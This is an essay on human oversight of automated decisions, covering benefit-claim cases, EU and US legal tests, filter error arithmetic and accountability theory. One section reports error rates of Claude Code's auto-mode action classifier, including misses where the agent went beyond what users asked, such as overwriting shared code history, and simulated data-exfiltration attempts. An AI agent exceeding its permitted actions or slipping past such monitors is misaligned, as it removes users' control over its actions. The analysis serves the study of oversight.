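# Human approval of consequential automated decisions, and why filters cannot carry accountability

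## The parts of an automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people would otherwise make, or to recommend decisions that people then confirm. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists benefit eligibility, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval among its uses. Some of these systems apply rules written by programmers. Others use a model, a program that finds patterns in large amounts of past data and applies them to new cases. Both kinds make mistakes, and organisations usually add two safeguards: an automated filter that checks the output, and a person who approves it.

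### One claim, from model to appeal

A hypothetical agency pays unemployment benefit and receives 10,000 claims a month. It has bought a model from a software company. For each claim, the model uses the application form, the claimant's payslips and the tax authority's income records to recommend whether to grant the claim and how much to pay. One claimant, a warehouse worker, lost her job in March. Her last payslip is dated April because it includes holiday pay she had already earned. The model treats the payslip as a sign that she still has a job and recommends refusal.

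The recommendation goes first to an output filter, an automated check that allows, blocks or flags a model's output before it takes effect. This filter checks that the draft letter gives a legal ground and contains no other claimants' personal data, and it flags any claim whose fraud score is above the agency's threshold. The warehouse worker's letter is properly written and passes, even though its premise is false.

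Next, a caseworker has to approve it. The agency employs ten caseworkers, so over twenty working days each handles 50 claims a day, at about nine minutes a claim if they do nothing else. The caseworker approves it. The agency's payment system then closes the claim and sends the letter. This step is the execution of the decision, when it begins to affect somebody. The claimant reads the letter and appeals, and a second official, who had no part in the refusal, reopens the file.

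The software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer, two terms from the European Union's 2024 AI Act. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. An agency that built its own model would be both. The caseworker is the reviewer, and the warehouse worker is the affected person.

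The provider trained the model and may update it later. The agency chose to buy it, set the fraud threshold and decided that ten caseworkers were enough. The reviewer gives the approval but made none of those choices. The claimant can act only after the decision, and only if she realises that something went wrong. The EDPS points out that people do not always know that software had a part in a decision about them.

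### Which decisions are consequential

A consequential decision is one with a legal, material or similarly serious effect on a person or organisation, such as refusing a benefit, but not choosing the order in which the agency prints its letters. Three official texts make this distinction, and they differ more than their wording suggests.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets the test for federal agencies in the United States. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on such things as civil rights, access to credit or government services, and health. A score that is only one of many papers in a file might not count as a principal basis. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies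 must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits and the detection of benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed use does not fit the definition must document that in writing.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. The test requires both a serious effect and the absence of a person. How much a person must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated is a separate legal question.

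The AI Act uses a list instead of a general test to identify "high-risk" systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Annex III* names eight areas and the specific uses within each that count. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Lawmakers included these systems because claimants typically depend on the benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority that pays them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Recital 58*. The duties attached to the list are not yet in force. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

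Adding a caseworker changes the answer under only one of these texts, Article 22, where a decision falls outside the right if the caseworker really makes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk class simply by requiring it. Vought likewise allows a high-impact finding with or without human oversight.

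The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies as high-risk a model that recommends unemployment benefit to a case handler. It also classifies as high-risk a system that only flags suspicious claims for a human to investigate, because the flag itself can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

The three texts treat translation differently. Suppose a claimant fills in her form in Polish, and the agency uses a separate AI tool to translate it for the caseworker. In the European Commission's view, this tool falls within the benefits entry but is exempt from the high-risk class, because translation is an unavoidable step that does not decide eligibility. Vought lists translation as a presumed high-impact use when it serves an interaction that "directly informs an agency decision or action", which a translated claim form plainly does. It is up to the agency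 to rebut that presumption. Article 22 does not apply to the tool, because a caseworker makes the decision.

The texts disagree partly because they classify different things. The AI Act classifies systems by purpose, M-25-21 classifies outputs by their weight, and Article 22 applies to whole decisions. On substance, the American presumption seems sounder, at least when the caseworker can't read Polish, because the caseworker may have no way to notice if the tool turns "I stopped working in March" into "I have worked since March". The European exemption is also fairly narrow. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked AI systems as one system when their joint output materially influences an individual decision, so an agency that fed the translation straight into its eligibility model could lose the exemption.

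M-25-21 covers effects on an "individual or entity", which includes organisations, while the European Commission leaves companies' claims for reimbursement outside the benefits entry. A wrongly refused payment can close a small firm, which is a good reason to count organisations among those a consequential decision can affect.

### In the loop, on the loop and full automation

People often call the approving caseworker a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that the phrase now covers very different arrangements, from a person who labels training examples to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting the arrangements by what causes the decision. A human is in the loop when no decision can take effect until that person contributes, for instance by approving it. A human is on the loop when the system acts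 by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

The benefits agency could install a gate, which holds every decision until a caseworker approves it, or a switch, which lets each recommendation take effect after, say, 24 hours unless a caseworker stops it. The two might look much the same on an ordinary day. But when half the caseworkers are off sick, the gate adds 250 claims a day to a backlog, while the switch lets 250 decisions a day take effect without anyone looking at them. An influential scale of automation levels puts approval and a limited time to veto on neighbouring steps, five and six, which suggests that the second is only slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them, and the sick-day example supports their argument.

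Under full automation, nobody can stop an individual decision before it takes effect. Staff may still read the logs every week and adjust the model. Baum and Laux count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, because it corrects future decisions. But it doesn't help a claimant whose payments have already stopped, and for her the process is fully automatic until she appeals.

One organisation can use all three at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. A benefits agency might grant claims automatically but hold refusals for a person to approve. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on the action and can't be answered for the system as a whole.

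It also leaves out what the person can see or change. One caseworker may have a screen with just a name, a recommendation and two buttons. Another at the same gate may be able to open the payslips, see which record led to the refusal, change the outcome and phone the claimant. Both are in the loop, but only the second has much chance of discovering that the April payslip was holiday pay.

Requiring human approval does not prevent rubber-stamping, which is approving outputs without examining them. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they lacked time, training and clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme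 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff could in theory override the notices and understood enough to do so, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

Drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the job. Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee any of these. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person who monitors the system and can stop it may protect people better than one who approves each decision perfunctorily. That seems right where the monitor has time to look at decisions before they take effect, but one monitor would not have time at 500 claims a day.

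### Three kinds of guardrail

An automated safeguard called a "guardrail" can be a content filter, a filter on actions or a fixed limit, and these fail in different ways.

A content filter checks what a model writes or draws, or what a user asks of it. The agency's check on its decision letters is a content filter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, mentions "runtime prompt guardrails", content classification and content filtering as measures that could stop AI systems from producing intimate images of people without their consent.

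An action filter becomes necessary once a model does more than write. Suppose the agency replaces its model with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, and lets it close claims and issue payments. The filter checks each step the agent proposes before the payment system receives it. It might hold any change of bank details that arrives the day before a payment is due. The EDPS uses "guardrails" in roughly this sense, for mechanisms that halt or modify a system's actions in conditions it cannot handle. Its briefing also describes a welfare system that should alert a human operator, and hand over if necessary, when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The warehouse worker's case is similar, and such a check might have prevented the refusal of her claim.

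A fixed limit involves no judgement about the case. For example, the agency can give the agent an account that has no permission to edit bank details or to send refusals. Baum and Laux discuss "authorization boundaries" that people set before a system operates, and access permissions are a plain example. An action filter has to distinguish suspicious changes of bank details from honest ones, and it will sometimes block an honest change or allow a suspicious one. An account without the permission can make neither, so staff must enter every honest change by hand. The limit also does not prevent mistakes in the work the agent is allowed to do: an agent that may draft refusals can still draft bad ones. Content filters and action filters are both output filters with measurable error rates. A permission has no such rate, although an administrator can set it wrongly.

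### Catching errors and answering for them

A filter and a caseworker both followed the rules and still let through the mistaken refusal of the warehouse worker's claim. A check for conflicting income records might have caught the mistake, or a reviewer with the payslip on the screen, or perhaps only the appeal. In principle, the agency can compare these safeguards' error rates by testing each one on claims whose correct outcome it already knows.

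No test of that kind will settle who answers for the mistake. That question is about who must explain and justify the refusal, to whom, and what happens to them if the explanation is poor. The agency could halve its wrongful refusals with a better filter and still have nobody who can tell this claimant why hers happened. Appointing a senior official to answer for every refusal would make someone accountable, but it might not catch any more errors.

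## What an output filter can and cannot judge

An output filter takes an input, gives it a score, compares the score with a threshold and triggers an action. Suppose the benefits agency, whose filter let the warehouse worker's mistaken refusal through, buys another one to catch wrong decisions before they take effect. The input is the draft letter, and the score estimates the probability that the decision is wrong. If a letter scores above the threshold, the agency holds it for a longer check. Another agency might block the letter outright or only record it in a log.

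The filter's miss rate is the share of wrong decisions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound decisions it stops. A stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares misses and false alarms to the two kinds of error in a statistical test.

A vendor's claim that its filter catches 95% of errors means little without the false alarm rate, since a filter that stops every letter catches 100%. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) accounts for this by adjusting each monitor's threshold until the monitor flags exactly as many harmless items as the language model itself refused, and only then counting the harmful items it catches. An agency could compare two filters the same way, using old claims whose correct outcome it knows.

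### Rare errors and false alarms

Suppose 100 of the agency's 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong, and the new filter has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It flags 90 of the wrong decisions and lets 10 through. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 sound decisions, which is 198. Of the 288 decisions it flags, 90, or about 31%, are actually wrong.

Now suppose the agency improves its model, so that only 10 decisions in 10,000 are wrong. The filter catches nine of them and also flags about 200 sound decisions, so only 4% of its flags are right. The percentage is this low because wrong decisions have become rarer, while the filter is unchanged and has as many sound decisions to flag by mistake as before.

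| Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Wrong and flagged | Wrong and let through | Sound but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 180 | 83% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 190 | 70% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 200 | 4% |

The top row can mislead, because developers often test filters on sets that are half harmful and half harmless. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, warns that such a balanced set reveals little about how many flags will be wrong when harm is rare, so it also calculates the share of flags that would be correct if 1%, 5% or 10% of the texts were harmful. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. When 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, the agency's filter classifies 97.9% of the decisions correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

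A 2024 trial that screened people shows how large the effect can be, and the same arithmetic applies to screening a model's outputs. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, tried using airline data to find people who still received Child Benefit after moving abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC started with a random sample of 200,000 claimants and opened 3,656 enquiries. It judged 61% of the claimants it investigated ineligible. The other 1,400 or so, about 0.7% of the sample, had done nothing wrong but accounted for 39% of the enquiries.

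The wider rollout in 2025 went worse. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that about 14,400 of the 23,700 cases closed by late July 2026, roughly three in five, involved claimants who were eligible. That may be an undercount, because HMRC stops paying people who don't reply, and some of them may have been eligible.

Other systems have similar records. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that about two-thirds of the housing benefit claims a British government system flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors for AI agents concerned safe behaviour. All these figures give the share of flags that were wrong, which depends on how common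 real problems were as well as on the filter. People easily mistake this share for the false alarm rate, which is a different measure.

### Where to set the threshold

A filter whose flags are mostly wrong may still be worth having if a miss does much more damage than a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the decision threshold from how much damage each kind of error does.

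Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the agency flags the decision, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. If it lets the decision through, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × F < p × M

and rearranging gives the rule: flag when p > F / (F + M).

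Say a false alarm costs £20 in staff time and delay, and a miss costs £380. The agency should hold any letter whose chance of being wrong is above 20 / (20 + 380), or 5%, even though most of the letters it holds will be fine. Each cost is the difference between what the agency pays if it holds the letter and what it pays if it sends it. If correcting an error also takes £20 of staff time, the agency should subtract that from the cost of a miss, because it pays the £20 only when it catches the error.

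At the same costs, a filter can cost more than it saves when wrong decisions are rare. With 100 wrong decisions a month, the filter prevents 90 misses, worth £34,200, and causes 198 false alarms, which cost £3,960. With 10, it prevents £3,420 of harm but its false alarms cost about £4,000, so the agency would do better to raise the threshold.

The agency would also have to correct the scores. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that the rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5 in every 100 decisions with a score of 5% are wrong. Elkan proved a formula for adjusting probabilities when errors become more or less common. Evidence that justified a score of 31% when 1% of decisions were wrong justifies only about 4% when 0.1% are. An agency that doesn't trust its scores can instead try many thresholds on past cases and keep the one with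 the lowest total cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes both methods.

No formula supplies F and M, however. The £380 might cover the claimant's missed rent, the interest on what she borrows and some allowance for a frightening month. An agency that counted only its own expenses might put a miss at £60, the cost of handling an appeal, and its threshold would rise to 25%. An agency that put the harm of a month without income at £980 would set it at 2%. A statistician can calculate the threshold but has no special authority on how much the claimant's month should count. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgement, even if they accept the software's default without realising they are making one.

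Elkan notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, not just money, and that they can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a card company loses $20 by annoying a customer whose honest payment it refuses, and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent payment it approves. Counting its other gains, the company should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 payment only above about 23%. Most of the large payments it refuses could therefore be honest. The benefits agency could likewise use a lower threshold for claimants with no savings.

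HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, without properly working out how much harm a false alarm would do. A family with one child gets £27.05 a week. HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden, but some received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and some told reporters about money trouble and stress. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had not properly considered how much risk it was willing to accept. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. That is less than 25p for each eligible claimant it had investigated, so compensation would be a very poor measure of the harm a false alarm does.

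### A filter for an agent's actions

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it originally asked for permission before most of these actions. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped paying close attention. In 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode, in which an action filter handles most of these approvals. The filter is a useful example because Anthropic has published its error rates.

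Routine steps, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For riskier ones, a separate language model, the classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

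Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' work. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower stage cut that to 0.4%. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had done something dangerous beyond what the user had asked for. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of these, and the full system missed 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside, the quick stage alone missed 1.8% and the full system missed 5.7%.

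The design determines the direction of these changes, because the slower stage only reviews actions that the quick stage would have blocked. It can release them, rightly or wrongly, but it can't catch anything the quick stage let through. Adding the slower stage can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile again depends on how rare dangerous actions are and how much harm each kind of error does. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the slower stage would prevent about 800 needless blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile unless a miss is about 800 times as bad as a needless block. Anthropic has also limited the harm of needless blocks, because the agent usually tries another way and the system turns to the user only after repeated blocks. But a miss that wipes a company's production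 database could easily be 800 times as bad as a retry, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The rate also depends on the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 70.3% and a false alarm rate of 31.9% on the actions the classifier evaluated, and attributed this result to the different workload. An organisation that buys a filter based on published error rates should expect different rates on its own cases.

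In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version that did more good than harm. That isn't surprising, since a user might say "clean up" whether or not they would accept the overwriting.

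Anthropic has since changed the classifier and, after further tests, including a comparison with 1,053 paid testers, made auto mode the default. *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

### Two identical letters

Filters that read decision letters have an even clearer version of this problem. Suppose a man at the warehouse worker's old firm applies for benefit in the same week as she does. His April payslip looks just like hers, but he still works there. The model recommends refusing both claims, and the agency's template produces the same letter for each. It cites the right regulation, gives the April earnings as the reason and explains how to appeal. The refusal is correct for him but wrong for her, because she has left the firm, and a filter that reads only the letters cannot tell the two cases apart.

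The two letters differ only in names and addresses, which have no bearing on who has a job. A filter that reads only the letters therefore gives both the same score, and any threshold flags both or neither. So the filter must either miss her refusal or raise a false alarm over his. A larger model or more training data would not help, because the difference between the two cases isn't in the text.

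Even a perfectly calibrated filter can only score each of such letters at the group's average error rate. If six out of 200 are wrong, each one should score 3%. A 5% threshold would then let all 200 through, including the six that are wrong, while a 2% threshold would stop them all, including the 194 that are sound.

Something very similar happened in Northern Ireland. People who flew out and came home across the land border from the Republic of Ireland had a flight out and no flight back in the airline data, just like people who had emigrated. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and Marks reported that 744 of them were eligible. No threshold could have separated emigrants from returning travellers using that data.

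A text filter can catch many errors from the letter alone. Some letters cite a repealed regulation, contain sums that don't add up, or include a paragraph from somebody else's case. Wrong decisions may also cluster in letters with certain features, such as a payslip dated just after a job ended, and a filter can learn to give those letters a higher score. The argument applies only to the errors that remain once the filter has used every clue in the letter, and a model that writes fluent, properly formatted refusals whether or not they are correct leaves few clues.

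### Giving the filter the case file

If the filter were also given the payslips, the tax records and the date the employer reported that the job had ended, it could distinguish the warehouse worker from the man who still works there.

Giving a filter more context does help. As with the two letters, the same code upload can be routine or a serious leak, depending on whether its destination is private or public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that after engineers gave a classifier this information and other context, its miss rate on artificial attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

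HMRC did the opposite. In its trial, staff checked payroll records before opening an enquiry, which removed 12% of the matches, people who evidently still had jobs in Britain. For the wider rollout, HMRC moved this check to the end of the process. The share of investigated matches that turned out to be ineligible fell from 54% to 38%. The move can't explain the whole difference, because other things also changed, including the period the travel data covered. But the National Audit Office concluded that the move made eligible claimants more likely to lose their payments, and HMRC later brought the early check back.

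To judge whether a refusal is wrong, the filter must determine from the file whether the claimant is entitled to the benefit, which is the same question the first model was used to answer. The filter is then a second decision model, and the agency needs to know its error rates for the same reasons it needs to know the first model's.

A second model can still help a great deal, depending on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If both models learned from the same past decisions, both may treat any payslip dated after a job ended as proof of work. The filter could then miss 10% of errors on average but close to 100% of those affecting people who received holiday pay after leaving a job, because it would repeat the first model's mistake. The agency could add a third model to check the second, but it would also have to find out whether the third makes different mistakes.

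Some facts aren't in the file. HMRC's payroll records don't cover the self-employed. An employer may report a leaving date late or not at all. In Claude Code, only the user may know what they meant by "clean up". More reading won't settle such cases, but a phone call might.

### What filters do well

Filters are still worth using. The agency's caseworkers take nine minutes to go through a letter, so a month's 10,000 letters take them 1,500 hours. A program can check all of them in minutes for a missing legal ground or a stranger's address, before any go out, and it applies the same test to every letter.

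Fatigue doesn't affect a filter either. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session had lasted. A badly chosen rule will be wrong in the same way every time, but a repeated error is easier to find and correct than one that depends on how a particular caseworker was feeling that day.

Filters are most reliable when an organisation can replace the score with a hard limit. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends building fixed rules into the system for an agent's riskier actions rather than instructing the agent to behave. It reserves model-based filters for harms that are hard to define in advance, such as offensive content. It also recommends refusing an action automatically when the person who should approve it can't be reached.

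Such rules are limited in number, though. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain English and estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce at most about one in six. Many of the others depend on content or meaning. A permission can block a particular command or folder, but enforcing "never commit secrets" requires recognising a secret. Similarly, the benefits agency can easily have a computer enforce "send no refusal without a legal ground", but the computer would have to decide the claim to enforce "refuse nobody who has lost their job".

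## What accountability requires, and whether a filter can meet it

A page often attributed to a 1979 IBM training course reads, "A computer can never be held accountable," and continues that a computer must therefore never make a management decision.

The page may well be genuine, but the evidence for attributing it to IBM is one image and the word of the person who posted it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes the page first appeared online in February 2017, when a Twitter user posted an image of it. The user said it came from internal training in 1979, and later said a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's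 own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but points to no document.

Even if the page is genuine, it only shows what somebody at IBM thought, so the claim still needs an argument. The "therefore" needs one too, because an agency could let a computer make decisions and the agency could still answer for them, much as dog owners answer for what their dogs do.

### An actor and a forum

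The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned. People now mostly use the word for what authorities owe to citizens, but they also use it for almost anything good about government. For that reason the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

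The actor can be a person or an organisation. In the warehouse worker's case it could be the benefits agency or one of its officials. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a court or an audit office. One actor can have several forums and treat them very differently. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites the finding that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The benefits agency could likewise give its ministry excellent figures on the cost of each claim while a refused claimant can't reach anyone by phone.

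The obligation to give an account can be formal, like a summons, or informal, like the pressure to hold a press conference. Either way, the actor owes the account to a particular forum, so publishing statistics for anyone to read is not enough. The account must justify the decision as well as explain it. "Your last payslip was dated April" explains a refusal, but to justify it the agency would have to defend treating any late payslip as proof of a job.

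The forum can then ask why nobody compared the payslip with the date the job ended, and it might decide that the agency was careless. The consequences could be a fine, a dismissal, bad publicity or an order changing the decision. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get results. For him, accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

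The official who hears the warehouse worker's appeal can overturn the refusal, which Bovens counts as a consequence. But she is a forum in this sense only if she also asks the agency why it refused the claim. If she just recalculates the claim, the worker gets her money without anyone accounting for the refusal.

### What accountability is not

Many things caused the refusal, including the employer's payroll calendar, the model, the filter that passed the letter and the caseworker who approved it. Being one of the causes doesn't make something accountable, since a payroll calendar can't have a duty to explain the refusal.

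Moral responsibility is about who deserves praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that it makes no sense to blame a person for an accident she could not have avoided. A director who joined the agency a week after the refusal does not deserve blame for it, but a parliamentary committee can still expect her to explain it. Lechterman reports that some philosophers treat responsibility as a precondition of accountability, while Helen Nissenbaum holds that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines have done. Nissenbaum's usage fits organisations better, since directors regularly answer for things they didn't do.

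Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes liable parties, who step forward to compensate, from accountable parties, who step forward to answer. An insurer, for example, can pay a claimant in full without explaining anything.

Explainability is a property of a system, namely how well people can understand how it reaches its outputs. It can help an actor give an account, but somebody still has to give that account and somebody has to judge it. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call explainability without accountability "description without judgement". Even access to a system's workings may not produce an explanation. Lechterman recalls that when the discussion site Reddit published the code of its content moderation algorithm, prominent computer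 scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes a proposal to fit robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. A similar log at the agency might show that the filter gave the warehouse worker's letter a 3% chance of being wrong and passed it because the threshold was 5%. The log would be good evidence for a forum, if one ever asked for it, but it would not show why anyone thought 5% was acceptable.

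### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm, and identified four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues have since applied them to machine learning.

She called one barrier "many hands". So many people contribute to a piece of software that no single person seems to have caused the harm. The agency's provider may have trained another company's model on data that a third company collected, and then an official the provider never met chose the threshold.

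Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of computing. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because some error is inevitable in a statistical system. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate, as its engineers promised. The engineers could excuse every missed tumour by saying that the system is performing as expected. The agency could say the same of a filter with a 10% miss rate, even though a person saw that rate and decided to go ahead.

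People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal part but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues describe a newer version in which a manufacturer blames the human user for what its machine did, citing Tesla and its Autopilot system as an example.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights in their software but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does. If the provider treats the filter's design as a trade secret, the agency may be unable to explain to a tribunal how the filter works.

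An output filter can raise all four barriers at once. It involves more people and often another company's trade secrets, its error rate makes each miss look normal, and it gives everyone one more thing to blame.

### The argument in three premises

The IBM line can be turned into an argument about filters:

1. An accountable party must be able to answer to a forum, bear consequences and change its conduct for reasons.
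2. A filter cannot do these things.
3. Installing a filter does not release the people and organisations that chose it, tuned it and relied on it.

Accountability for what the filter does therefore stays with those people and organisations.

Premise 1 requires slightly more than Bovens's definition, which covers answering and bearing consequences but not changing in response to reasons. He would presumably count a company as accountable even if it paid its fines and carried on as before. The addition is reasonable because a forum's questions have little point if no answer could change anything. Even without it, a filter would still have to answer and bear consequences to be accountable, so the argument depends little on the addition.

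### Filters that write reasons

Premise 2 was easier to defend when filters produced only a score. A 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog argues that a computer can process only the kinds of data its makers equipped it to receive, so a new kind of consideration cannot enter its decision. That is true of a credit-scoring program with twelve fixed fields, but much less true of a language model, which accepts almost anything a person can type.

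Suppose the agency's filter is a language model with access to the case file. It passes the refusal and writes that the April payslip shows continuing work. The claimant replies that the April payment was for holiday she had already earned. The model withdraws its reason and holds the letter. It has given a reason, responded to an objection and changed its verdict because the objection was sound, which some caseworkers fail to do.

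One reply is that the written reason may have little to do with what produced the verdict. Lechterman notes that the settings inside a deep learning system can be practically unknowable, even to experts. This reply has some force, but people also justify decisions with reasons they thought of after deciding, and forums still hold them to account.

A harder problem is that the filter owes nobody an answer. It replies to the claimant because the agency connected it to a chat window, and it will stop when the agency disconnects it. If its reasons are false, the claimant has a complaint against the agency, just as she would if a printed leaflet were wrong. The filter also can't answer for the choices that mattered most. It can generate a defence of a 5% threshold, but it didn't choose that threshold, and a forum that found the defence inadequate would have to question whoever did. Correcting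 the filter in one conversation also doesn't help the next claimant with an April payslip unless somebody arranges for the correction to carry over.

So a filter can supply much of the text of an account. The agency still has to stand behind it.

### Retraining as a punishment

An engineer can retrain a filter that keeps passing bad refusals, or switch it off. According to Lechterman, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that current AI systems, like animals, lack the intentions that would make them responsible for wrongdoing, but can be accountable for it because people can sanction them by modifying or deleting them. A commenter on Andy Masley's blog similarly argues that the entire purpose of holding people accountable is to change or stop bad behaviour, which AI training does, and that only someone who thinks punishment has to hurt would deny that AI can be accountable.

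This is a good objection. If retraining stops the filter from passing refusals based on holiday pay, next month's claimants benefit whether or not anything suffered, and they benefit more than they would from a fine that changed nothing.

But the agency or its provider does the retraining, when it chooses to and at its own expense. A court that wanted the filter retrained would have to order one of them to do it, and threatening the filter would do little if they failed to comply. A forum may also want an explanation of the decision to retrain, or to put it off for a year.

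The prospect of consequences also affects behavior. Bovens notes that accountability is partly about prevention, and an official who expects questions from an audit office may look at a threshold more carefully before approving it. A classifier that scores letters does not become more careful because an engineer might retrain it. A more sophisticated AI agent might take possible retraining into account, so this part of the reply depends on the system.

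### Companies and electronic persons

Courts regularly hold companies to account, even though a company has no body to imprison and no feelings to hurt. List thinks AI systems could be held to account in the same way. He starts from the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts found nobody legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, List argues that the law should have held the company itself responsible.

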